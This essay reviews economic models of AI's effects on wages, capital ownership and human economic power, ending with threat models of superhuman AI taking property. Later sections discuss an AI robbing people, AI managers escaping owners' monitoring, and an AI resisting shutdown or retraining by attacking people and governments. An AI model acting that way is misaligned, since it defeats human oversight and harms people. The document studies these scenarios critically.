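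Restrepo applies this even to work that seems to require a human touch. He asks whether people would insist on a human therapist if they could have the AI equivalent of a team of the world's best therapists, available at any hour. The argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get better, but less so for a wedding speech or a live concert, where people partly want a person to do it. Computing power can't supply that, so the cap doesn't apply to such work.

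### Korinek and Suh's race between automation and capital

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages would change as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can perform every task people can. In the model, production requires many small tasks of varying complexity. Machines can do all tasks below a certain complexity, and that limit rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so a surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

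The wage depends on whether people or machines are scarcer per task. In a hypothetical economy with 100 people and 400 machines, a machine does as much work as a person at any task it can do. If machines can do 70 of every 100 tasks, each of those tasks gets 5.7 machines, while each of the other 30 gets 3.3 people. People are scarcer and earn more than machines do. If machines can do 85 of the tasks, each gets 4.7 machines, but there would be 6.7 people for each of the remaining 15. Some people then move to tasks that machines can do, and everyone earns what a machine earns. People lose their wage advantage when machines can do 80% of the tasks, which equals the machines' share of all people and machines together.

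Automation raises wages at first, by making the economy more productive, and later lowers them, by crowding people into fewer tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise for decades, until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 per cent before automation reaches 91 per cent of tasks.

Building more machines makes labour scarce again, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the first, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1 per cent a year, and wages rise roughly in step with output, which grows by about 2 per cent a year. In the second, machines can do every task within 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete, while output growth eventually reaches 18 per cent a year. *Economic Policy Challenges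 for the Age of AI* (2024) adds that labour's share of income falls sharply in this scenario. In the third, full automation takes 5 years and wages collapse after about 3. In the fourth, AI quickly automates a large part of the economy, but a long tail of hard tasks remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9, once investment has caught up.

Wages can also rise while labour's share of income falls. When some tasks always remain for people, the parameter values in these simulations imply the following long-run growth rates.

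| Yearly fall in the share of tasks only people can do | Wage growth | Output growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 2 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 12 per cent | 12 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 20 per cent | none | 18 per cent |

In the middle row, workers get richer quickly, but their share of income tends to zero because output grows even faster. Korinek and Suh state that the share tends to one in this case, but that is inconsistent with their own growth rates.

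The model leaves out much that affects workers' leverage. A single representative household owns all the capital and supplies all the labour, so a collapse in wages never leaves anyone poor. Perfect competition sets wages, without unions or individual bargaining. The 5- and 20-year timetables come from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. The scenarios are most useful for showing how sensitive wages are to the speed and completeness of automation.

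Korinek and Suh also consider deliberate limits on automation. Societies could reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages rising even if machines could do everything. Slowing automation could also bring workers large gains, but the economy would give up a growing fraction of its output.

### Restrepo's economy in which nobody would miss human work

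Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all valuable work and that computing power will grow without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not have to. Energy production, science and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts and judicial work may be supplementary.

AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. A fixed number of people can't keep pace with growing computing power, so any bottleneck left to them alone would hold everything else back. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human. Restrepo suggests that this could leave much of today's labour market in place, but without the prospect of ever-rising wages.

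Output then depends on computing power and labour added together, rather than multiplied as before, so a general strike reduces it far less. Suppose output today is computing power raised to the 0.4 multiplied by labour raised to the 0.6. If half of all workers stop, output falls by 34 per cent, and if everyone stops, it falls to zero. In Restrepo's economy, if computers produce 980 of every 1,000 units and people the other 20, a strike by everyone cuts output by 2 per cent. That loss equals the wages the strikers give up, so the owners of the computers lose nothing.

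Under Mohseni's bargaining condition, people get slightly more. An AI that could produce 98 per cent of its output alone would give up at most the remaining 2 per cent in exchange for human help, unless people could also threaten it.

Labour's share of income tends to zero in Restrepo's model because computing power can grow without limit while the value of human work is capped. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹, equivalent to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. In the long run computers might reach 10⁵⁴, and all human brains together would then supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total.

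Yet Restrepo also proves that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could earn more by moving to a zone without AI and producing as they used to. In a competitive economy, nobody would gain from such a move, so wages outside the zone must be at least as high as inside it.

This is consistent with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two results use different starting points. Restrepo's earlier economy has no computing power, and people who moved to the zone would take only their skills. In Korinek and Suh's model with a fixed stock of capital, wages under full automation also return to what they would be if machines did nothing. Workers lose the extra pay they earned from being scarce in an economy full of machines. For someone living on today's wages, that loss matters more than Restrepo's guarantee.

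Wages could still keep growing if AI also does science. In Restrepo's extended model, output grows at g × (1 + 1/β) and the level of technology grows at g/β, with wages growing in line with technology. Here g is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If g is 10 per cent and β is 2, output grows by 15 per cent a year and wages by 5 per cent. Workers' pay would double about every 14 years, while their share of income would halve about every 7.

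| Model and assumption | Wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, slow automation | Keep rising | Falls slightly |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation in 5 or 20 years | Collapse | Tends to zero |
| Korinek and Suh, burst of automation with a long tail | Collapse, then recover | Falls, then recovers |
| Restrepo, AI produces but does no science | Reach a ceiling | Tends to zero |
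| Restrepo, AI also does science | Keep rising | Tends to zero |

How suddenly workers lose their leverage depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and people have time to change jobs. If the obstacle is that AI can't yet do a task, firms may automate that task everywhere as soon as AI can do it. When it was the last task left to people with a certain skill, their pay drops at once. Until then, those people may earn a large premium, and they have the most leverage just before the task is automated.

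### Comparative advantage with far more able agents

The economist David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage gives a more hopeful answer. People can gain from trading with someone who is better at everything, because even the most able party can't do two things at once.

Say an AI agent can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, using robots for the cooking. Rosa can write one report or cook one meal in that time. The agent gives up five reports for each meal it cooks, while Rosa gives up only one. If Rosa works alone for ten hours, she can have five meals and five reports. If she cooks ten meals and trades five of them to the agent for three reports each, she has five meals and fifteen reports, a gain of ten reports. The agent also gains ten, because it gives Rosa fifteen reports for the five meals and would have given up twenty-five to cook them itself.

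If the agent becomes ten times faster at both tasks, it still gives up five reports to make a meal, so the same trade is still worthwhile. Being worse at everything therefore doesn't by itself exclude people from the economy. Benzell and Fradkin discuss this argument in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, using the common analogy that AI is to people as people are to ants. Some think people would still find something worth buying from ants, because people's own time is valuable.

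People don't hire ants, partly because dealing with a trading partner takes time and effort. Each meal the agent buys from Rosa saves it 72 seconds, the time it needs to write two reports. If ordering the meal, checking it and handling late deliveries take longer than that, the agent is better off cooking. When the agent becomes ten times faster, the saving shrinks to about 7 seconds. Its absolute ability therefore matters, unless Rosa has a cheap agent of her own to handle these tasks.

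The argument also doesn't show that wages will stay above any particular level. Suppose reports sell for 1 and meals for 3, so Rosa earns 30 in a ten-hour day. Then AI companies become able to run unlimited copies of the agent for 2 an hour each. Competition pushes the price of a report down to 0.02 and the price of a meal to 0.10. Rosa should still cook, and each meal now buys five reports instead of three, but her daily earnings have fallen by 97 per cent, from 30 to 1.

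This would be good news if everything Rosa needed became as cheap as reports, but her room still costs 10 a day. She could afford that when she earned 30, but not when she earns 1, and a company that wants the site for a data centre may push the rent higher. She can't go back to working alone either, because cooking takes space and energy.

Restrepo accepts that his guarantee about wages fails when other resources are scarce, since people in a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects the damage to be limited because AI would also expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that total income from labour and these resources would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But not every worker owns land as they own their labour, and Rosa, who has none, would receive no income from it.

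Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic about scarce resources. If the supply of minerals or land can't grow with the economy, wages eventually fall to what machines earn, even if some tasks always remain for people. In their simulation, wages peak after about 10 years, even though automation is slow and such resources account for a tenth of all income.

### When superintelligence is useless to everyone else

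*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) finds some equilibria in which the most powerful agents bring weaker ones no economic benefit. This seems to contradict comparative advantage.

In the model, a fixed amount of money circulates among agents, each of which may be a person, an AI system or a whole country. Each agent sets a permanent split of its spending between its own products and those of others. It keeps the money it spends on its own products, but money it spends on others' products returns only if someone spends it back. Each agent aims to maximize its long-run benefit per round.

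Suppose there are two agents, A and B, and A gets a benefit of 1 for each dollar it spends on itself and b for each dollar it spends on B. If B spends everything on A while A spends only on itself, A ends up with all the money and gets a benefit of 1 per round. If A also spends everything on B, it holds half the money on average and gets a benefit of b/2. So A does at least as well by buying from B only if b is at least 2. Cai and colleagues prove more generally that no equilibrium includes trade unless each side can at least double its benefit per dollar. Even then, there can be an equilibrium without trade, because anyone who buys first loses their money.

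In one example with three agents, the first could get a benefit of 9.8 per dollar by buying from the second, but only 1 per dollar by buying from the third. It still does best by buying only from the third, because the third spends half its money on the first agent's products, while the second spends 1 per cent of its money on them.

The result about superintelligence involves two powerful AI agents and two people. Every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI agent than from either person, so the AI agents never buy from the people. If the people bought from the AI agents, their money would never come back, so the people trade only with each other.

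Cai and colleagues assume that a dollar always buys the same benefit, but in a real market, a person with no customers would lower their price. If Rosa charges three reports for a meal that the agent would have to give up five reports to make, the agent gains by buying from her, however able it is. Cai and colleagues rule out this comparative advantage by fixing benefits so that a dollar spent on an AI agent always buys more than a dollar spent on a person. They also treat each agent's output as a single product and leave different types of goods to future work.

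A sick person might reasonably spend their last dollar on an AI system that cures them, but the model gives that purchase no lasting value because it counts only the long-run average and the money never returns. The result would change if people received money from outside the market. For example, if a government gave them new money each round, they could keep buying from the AI agents without selling them anything. Cai and colleagues plan to add a growing money supply and to give weight to short-term benefits.

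The model is right on one point, that people can't keep buying from AI systems without an income. But the model doesn't show that superintelligence is likely to be useless to them. Even in its worst case, people can still trade with each other, so they lose nothing they had before, as long as they, like Rosa, keep access to land and energy.

### Jobs and pay so far

White-collar work in the United States is the obvious place to look for an early effect. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research organisation, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, reported a shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs. There are about 31.9 million such jobs, and there would be 33.4 million if growth had followed its path from 2005 to 2019 (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April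 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

The report attributes the gap to firms hiring fewer people, not to layoffs, and cautions that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. A comparison of job postings points more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. The Burning Glass Institute adds that AI is opening new routes between jobs for workers who can reach them.

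According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), core white-collar sectors have also kept increasing their output with fewer workers. Employment in these sectors had fallen 1.9 per cent from its peak in November 2022, while private employment elsewhere rose 4.1 per cent.

When employers slow hiring instead of laying people off, existing staff keep their jobs but lose leverage, because they have fewer places to go if they quit and unhired applicants could replace them. A hiring slowdown also gives people less to organise against than mass layoffs do. Graduates whom nobody hired may never meet, unlike 500 workers dismissed from the same factory, who share a grievance. This could weaken the resistance that Jedlička expects.

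However, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports a more recent rise in job openings, to a rate of 4.6 per cent in October, the highest since May 2024. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, which seem to be among the fields most exposed to AI. The layoff rate was 1 per cent, close to its historic low. One month of advertised vacancies doesn't make up for a three-year decline, especially as the hiring rate didn't change, but it is evidence that employers still need office workers.

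Labour's share of output in US businesses outside farming was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the US Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, gives a peak of 66.2 per cent in 1960. The share in this series has varied more than Kulveit and colleagues suggest when they describe labour's share as staying near 60 per cent.

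AI can't have caused most of the decline, because workers' share of income had already been mostly between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. The economist Gregory Daco thinks the recent productivity gains also predate AI, according to *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, September 2026).

Pay and labour's share have sometimes moved in opposite directions, as can happen in the models. At the end of 2025, labour's share was 53.8 per cent, then a record low, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hourly pay had risen 1.3 per cent over the year after inflation. By the second quarter of 2026, pay was 0.1 per cent lower than a year earlier.

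None of these figures measures bargaining power directly. Phillips reads the falling share as a sign that labour's bargaining position has worsened markedly in five years, but other explanations are possible. If new software raises a worker's output from 200 to 250 and their pay rises from 120 to 130, labour's share falls from 60 to 52 per cent. The worker's leverage may have risen if the software is useless without them, or almost disappeared if it would run just as well without them. To tell which, a researcher would need to know what the firm would lose if the worker left.

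The quit rate is a closer measure of workers' leverage because it reflects how confident they are of finding another job. It slipped to 2.1 per cent in October, even as openings rose. Few layoffs and few resignations suggest that people with jobs feel fairly secure in them but less able to leave, which weakens their position when asking for a raise.

Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, argues that governments should prioritize full employment over cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, because tighter job markets "give workers options". If the government offered anyone a job at 20 an hour, private employers would have to offer about as much to attract staff, even if AI could do the work for 5. Some employers would use AI instead, so the government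 would have to employ more and more people to keep the wage at 20.

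## Whether owning capital would keep humans in charge

People who can't sell their work could still live on what they own. Capital is everything productive apart from labour, including machines, buildings, land and AI systems, and people own almost all of it. If courts and governments keep respecting property rights, humanity could enter an automated economy owning all of it and live on the income.

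Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, describes an economy in which people own everything, including the machines. The machines receive only what they need to keep running. People receive the value of their own work plus all the income from land and other resources that nobody can make more of. Suppose such an economy produces 1,000 and its machines use up 300 in power, repairs and replacements. People get the other 700, even if their own work contributes only 5.

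Humans could be rich on average even if no one needed them. But Rosa, the cook whose earnings fell to 1 a day, would get nothing from this economy unless she owned some of it.

### Which people would own it

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that, without strong redistribution, wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In the past, capital needed workers to use it, and workers were scarce. When the rich accumulated more capital, each unit of it therefore earned less and wages rose. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent. If robots can do the workers' jobs, extra capital stays useful and its share of income rises towards 100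 per cent.

Incomes would then become about as unequal as wealth. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of those shares, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Much of what poorer people own is housing, and a cheap house in Kansas City isn't used to make robots or energy. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income could settle at a level such as 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

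Inequality would keep growing if the rich saved more or earned higher returns. Ordinary savers can rarely invest in private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. New founders still overtake some old fortunes, but that would stop once the best entrepreneurs were AI systems that people owned and left to their heirs. After that, a family that squandered its money could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel expect nearly all wealth to end up with those who start richest, save most, take the right amount of risk and require their heirs to do the same, unless governments tax capital heavily and worldwide.

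Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) objects that a rising capital share need not reach 100 per cent. That would happen only if people had no comparative advantage in anything, or if capital kept earning enough to justify more saving however much already existed. Fast progress makes the second condition less likely because it makes old machines obsolete. Suppose savers want at least 5 per cent a year, and chips lose 30 per cent of their value a year, the rate that Trammell and Patel cite for the processors that run AI. Investors stop adding chips once a new one earns less than 35 per cent of its price a year. Capital's share might then settle at 60 or 70 per cent. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, also treat "capital dominance" as conditional, even when machines eventually do almost every task. A 100 per cent share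 is therefore less certain, but a share of 70 per cent would still leave Rosa badly off.

In his reply, *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises but disputes the premises. Trammell and Patel assume, mostly without saying so, that people will keep most of the capital, that they will invest it sensibly while AI systems outthink them, and that property claims will hold at any scale. They expect charitable trusts to accumulate wealth but don't consider that AI systems might. Mowshowitz is much less worried about inequality among people. He would be happy to be a thousand times richer and never age, even if someone else owned a galaxy, though he accepts that great wealth tends to turn into political power.

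### How newcomers could take the growth

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied to Trammell and Patel that the human share of capital would by default fall to roughly zero. He relied on a 2024 argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that does not require theft or war.

Millidge starts by noting that capital changes form. In a farming economy, wealth meant land. Industrialisation made factories and railways far more profitable than land, but owning land gave nobody a stake in them. Similarly, the most valuable assets of an automated economy may hardly exist yet.

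Buying a little of everything may not fully protect investors, because index funds hold established companies, while much of the growth in a period of upheaval comes from new ones. No fund can buy into every start-up, and some start-ups need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the shares.

Investors also fail to capture the full gain from the companies they do finance. Suppose a start-up needs 100 and will be worth 500. Investors who knew this could demand most of the company. But if they expect it to be worth 200 on average and compete with one another, they will accept half of it for their 100, and the founder ends up with 250. Similarly, a landlord who knew what each field yielded could take nearly all of a tenant's surplus, but had little idea what a factory on that field would earn.

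Stock markets provide a measure of how much growth goes to newcomers. Bernstein and Arnott (2003), in *Earnings Growth*, found that the US economy grew by 3.3 per cent a year after inflation during the twentieth century, while dividends per share grew by only 0.6 per cent. The difference went to new companies and newly issued shares. For every share that existed in 1926, there were about five and a half by late 2001. The gap averaged 3.3 percentage points across 16 countries and 2.3 points in the seven that escaped heavy war damage. Bernstein and Arnott suggest that rapid technological change can affect owners as a war does, by destroying the value of existing equipment and forcing them to share the rebuilt economy with whoever pays for the rebuilding.

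On these figures, if an American family had spent every dividend, its income as a share of the economy would have fallen over the century to about 7 per cent of its starting level. But stocks returned 6.7 per cent a year including dividends. Before taxes and fees, a family that spent no more than about half of that return would have kept pace with the economy. LeCompte's *Earnings per Share Growth in the Long Run* summarises a more favourable theoretical argument that large companies can buy back enough of their own shares for earnings per share to outgrow the economy.

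### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Millidge's historical example is the aristocracy. Landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power, when factories and railways needed huge investments, yet within two centuries they had become a minor force. *Social Class and the Spirit of Capitalism* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2005) notes that standard theories of inequality can't explain why such rich and educated people gained so little from industry. Doepke and Zilibotti's later model, in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* (2008), attributes this to upbringing. In the model, middle-class families whose work demanded effort and skill taught their children patience, while families living on rents taught theirs to enjoy leisure. People living on dividends from AI companies might well teach their children to enjoy leisure too.

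Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, examined what hereditary peers left when they died. The peers' wealth did not follow the price of farmland, which collapsed in the late nineteenth century, and began to fall only after the First World War. Britain doubled its top rate of inheritance tax to 40 per cent in 1920. The peers' decline broadly matched that of other rich people. According to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, their average wealth fell from over £20 million to about £5 million in today's money. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) reports that it later recovered to Victorian levels in real terms, but not relative to the rest of the economy.

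This suggests that the peers adapted to industry better than Millidge's account implies, and that taxes set by an elected government hurt them more than competition from manufacturers did. But the records begin in 1858, when Britain had been industrialising for decades, so they can't show how far landowners had already declined. Some later peers were industrialists who had received titles, and between the world wars their fortunes hid losses among the older families. Britain is also a mild case, since many nobles elsewhere lost their estates in revolutions.

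### How quickly a share shrinks

Millidge points out that even a small leak compounds. If the original owners lose a fraction ℓ of their share to newcomers in each round, the fraction of that share they have left after n rounds is

(1 − ℓ)ⁿ.

A round is roughly the time a new generation of companies takes to displace the old one. The formula applies the leak to everything the owners hold. If newcomers take only part of each round's gains, the owners' share falls more slowly. The last column of the table shows this case for an economy that doubles every round.

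| Leak per round | Per cent left after 10 rounds | Per cent left after 100 rounds | Per cent left after 100 rounds, if only new gains leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 90 | 37 | 61 |
| 5 per cent | 60 | 0.6 | 8 |

A hundred doublings would multiply the economy by about 10³⁰, so the long-run figures are hardly a forecast. The first ten doublings matter more. Millidge guesses that established owners now capture less than half of all new value. If the original owners lost half of the gains on their share at each doubling, they would hold 6 per cent of the economy after ten. Ten doublings would take about 234 years at 3 per cent annual growth and 26 years at 30 per cent.

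Owners whose share shrinks in this way can still get much richer. If they lose half the gains in each round, their wealth still grows by half each time, so after ten rounds they have about 58 times what they started with. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment.

### Spending and saving

The human share of wealth can fall even if humans lose none of what they own, if AI systems save a larger fraction of their income. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander discusses a future in which equally good AI advisers manage everyone's money, so that everyone earns the same return and today's differences in wealth last forever. For those differences to last, everyone must also save the same fraction of their income. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, lists greater patience among the ways AI systems could accumulate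 resources under ordinary property rules.

Suppose people and AI systems both earn 10 per cent a year on their wealth. The AI systems reinvest everything, while people, who have no other income, spend a fifth of what they earn. Human wealth then grows by 8 per cent a year and AI-held wealth by 10 per cent. After 50 years, the ratio of the first to the second has changed by a factor of

(1.08 / 1.10)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.40,

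a fall of 60 per cent, though people are 47 times richer than before.

How much this matters depends on how much of the wealth people start with. If they start with 99 per cent, they still hold 97.5 per cent after 50 years, and AI systems take about 250 years to catch up. If they start with half, their share falls to about 29 per cent after 50 years. Higher returns make people's share fall faster. If both sides earned 50 per cent a year and people still spent a fifth of their returns, the ratio of human to AI wealth would fall by 97 per cent in 50 years.

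But people who are 47 times richer don't need to keep spending a fifth of their income. Someone with 1 million who spent a fixed 20,000 a year would soon see their wealth grow at nearly 10 per cent, and it would never fall by more than a fifth relative to the AI systems' wealth. The rich can do this much more easily than people with little to invest. Over time, the most determined savers would therefore own most of whatever humanity still held, as Trammell and Patel expect. A stable human share could mean that a few thousand families and foundations had kept up with the AI systems and almost nobody else had.

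### Can AI systems own anything?

All this assumes that AI systems have wealth, but current law does not let them own assets in their own name. If investors get too little for financing an AI-run start-up, the difference goes to its other owners, who are people or companies that people own. So for now, Millidge's leak moves wealth from some people to others.

*The case for AI property rights* proposes changing the law, partly to give AI systems a reason not to rebel. AI systems would still need a way to acquire their first capital. The commoners who overtook the aristocracy had scarce labour and skills to sell. AI systems might also earn good money while they were scarce, but once anyone could run another copy, competition would push their pay down to roughly the cost of running them. *AI rights for human safety* suggests that whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything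 depends on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods.

Machines might also gain income other than wages. Korinek mentions that sufficiently intelligent machines might earn "agency rents", the extra income an agent can get because its owner can't fully monitor it.

AI systems can also control wealth that they don't own. For example, a billionaire's will might leave $1 billion to a charitable foundation and instruct its AI manager to make the fund grow for as long as possible. US law generally requires foundations to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, but a fund that earns 30 per cent a year would still grow by about a quarter. If the human trustees sign whatever the manager recommends, no living person really directs the money.

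### Ownership without control

Ordinary shareholders could end up in much the same position. Suppose people own every share in an AI-run company that earns 100. Their auditors can account for 90, and the managers spend the other 10 on computing capacity that they expect to pay off in several years. The owners can't tell whether this is a sound investment or serves the managers' own purposes. Dividends rise the following year, so nobody objects. People still own the whole company, so wealth statistics would show no problem.

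Shareholders have long known less than managers, yet American shareholders still earned 6.7 per cent a year through the twentieth century. But those managers were people who could go to prison or lose their reputations, and shareholders could hire equally capable people to check their work. Owners would gain little from dismissing an AI manager if every available replacement were a copy of the same model, or from inspecting its results if nobody could follow the accounts.

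Owners would be much safer if AI systems were reliably loyal. In the historical comparison, the aristocracy would hold 90 per cent of the land and also have 90 per cent of the industrialists working loyally for it. Better information would then help the owners instead of the newcomers, and the owners would lose much less to them. Millidge sees little commercial reason to build agents with independent long-term goals when obedient ones are more useful, though he expects competition to push gradually towards more autonomy.

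What happens to human-owned capital therefore depends more on whether owners can make AI systems loyal, and check that they are, than on who holds the shares at the start. Even loyal systems would serve people in proportion to what they owned, so Rosa would still have none working for her.

### Would a peaceful decline be bad?

Some people think the human share of the economy will probably fall but don't see this as a disaster. Many descendants of aristocrats control far less of the economy than their ancestors did, yet live better, with modern medicine and easy travel. People in an AI economy could likewise have long, comfortable lives while owning very little of it.

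There is also a moral argument for giving some AI systems freedom. Parents let their children grow up, become powerful and pursue aims of their own. If an AI system had a mind as rich as a person's, it would be hard to justify denying it the same freedom just because it runs on silicon, and treating it as permanent property would be a serious wrong. People who hold this view would still not accept a transition in which AI systems killed people, stole from them or made the planet uninhabitable.

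The comparison with the aristocracy is weakest here because aristocrats lost wealth and influence to other humans, who needed the same food, air and climate, and those who kept their citizenship could still vote. AI systems may compete with people for land and energy and have no use for anything people could offer in return. A comfortable life would then depend on the AI systems' continued goodwill. People could hardly buy back their influence, because they would have lost the wealth to do so.

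People could keep control for another century and still hand over a larger share if they decide that AI systems deserve it, but if they give up control first and regret it, they may be unable to recover it. This is a strong reason to move slowly. However, waiting could do harm if AI systems already have welfare that counts, and the people who profit from owning them are poorly placed to judge when the wait should end.

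## Whether superhuman agents would respect human property

Dilution is peaceful, and every owner keeps what they have, but only because someone can stop theft. Police, courts and armies do this well enough in most countries that economic models seldom mention it. If AI agents became stronger than all of these institutions, human owners would need some other protection.

### An economy without police

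The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein imagined a "jungle economy" where agents get goods through power instead of exchange. Agents are ranked by strength, anyone can take whatever they like from those below them without losing anything themselves, and the weak can't band together. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2018) adds an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, an idea from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If the AI is stronger than every person and can always use more resources, it ends up with everything. It doesn't need to be hostile to people, and if it ran out of uses for resources, it would leave the rest alone.

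If the AI's welfare counts, this outcome is also Pareto efficient, so efficiency can't distinguish a market from a jungle, where the strong can take what they want from the weak. The difference is that people in a market start with property that others have to pay for.

Gans then supposes that the AI must spend resources to gain power. In one example, 100 people own 10 units each. Overpowering the weakest person takes 0.2 units, the next 0.4, and so on up to 20 for the strongest. The AI gains by robbing the first 49 people but stops at the fiftieth, because overpowering that person would use up all 10 units it took from them. If overpowering each person took 4 units, the AI would rob them all. Defences can therefore protect property even when a determined AI could break through them, but the people with the weakest defences lose everything first.

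Gans argues that a paperclip-making AI might choose not to seek power. He assumes that an AI can improve only by creating other, specialised AIs, so to become powerful it would have to create one that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip AI would have the same problem controlling this specialist that people have controlling the paperclip AI. The specialist would be stronger and could take the paperclip AI's resources too, leaving nothing for paperclips. The paperclip AI would foresee this and get its resources through trade instead.

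Gans accepts that this reassurance no longer holds if an AI can improve itself and keep its original goals. It also fails if somebody, such as an army, deliberately builds a power-seeking AI. He concludes that an AI that can only trade can't make people worse off. This is too strong, because if the AI outbids a tenant for the land under their flat, the landlord gains and the tenant loses.

### Why each side might strike first

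In Gans's jungle, the AI can rob people, who can't fight back. *AI rights for human safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, considers AI systems whose power is closer to that of humans. Under current law, an AI system is property. If its goals overlap only partly with its owner's, the owner gains by shutting it down and running one that serves them better. An AI that can plan would foresee this and have reason to resist. Governments would side with the owner, so the AI would have reason to disable them too.

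Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between people and AI systems, in which either side can "attack" by trying to disempower the other permanently. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | People leave the AI alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves people alone | 3,000 each | AI gets 0, people get 5,000 |
| AI attacks | AI gets 5,000, people get 0 | 1,000 each |

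In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000 by staying peaceful.

Only the order of the payoffs matters. If peace were worth 5,500 to each side, neither would want to attack a peaceful opponent. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Their claim that conflict is almost certain unless AI systems have rights depends on that choice.

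Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A legal right not to be deleted helps only in some cases. If this right gives an AI that obeys 1,500 and the people who exploit it 3,500, the AI does better by obeying than by fighting for 1,000, and people do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a lone attacker could gain only 3,999, no division of that sum would give the AI more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. This kind of peace also depends on people exploiting the AI, because if they became kinder and left it alone, it could gain by attacking them.

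### What trade adds to the game

Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time and sue a buyer who didn't provide it. A contract not to go to war couldn't be enforced, because the winner could destroy or take over the court. But courts can enforce small deals, and the two sides can make one after another.

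In the model, each side gains 3 from every deal. After 1,667 deals, each has gained 5,001, more than a successful attack would have brought. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides now do best by trading.

This conclusion relies on the odd assumption that an attacker's total is 5,000 however long it has been trading, as if it had to give up all its earlier profits. A real attacker would probably keep those profits and compare the 5,000 with what it expected from future trade. It would then stay peaceful only if it expected at least 1,667 more deals.

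Salib and Goldstein say that giving less weight to later gains would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but it could remove the result altogether. If each deal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last, the two sides can expect about 1,000 more deals, worth 3,000 to each, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking. Trade is worth more than attacking only if the chance that a deal is the last is below 0.06 per cent. If human work became less useful and each deal brought the AI only 0.3 instead of 3, that chance would have to be below 0.006 per cent.

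Even when trade is worth more than war, each side should attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant AI systems rights early, while people could still force those systems to work for them. The promise would be believable because people would be giving up that advantage to make it.

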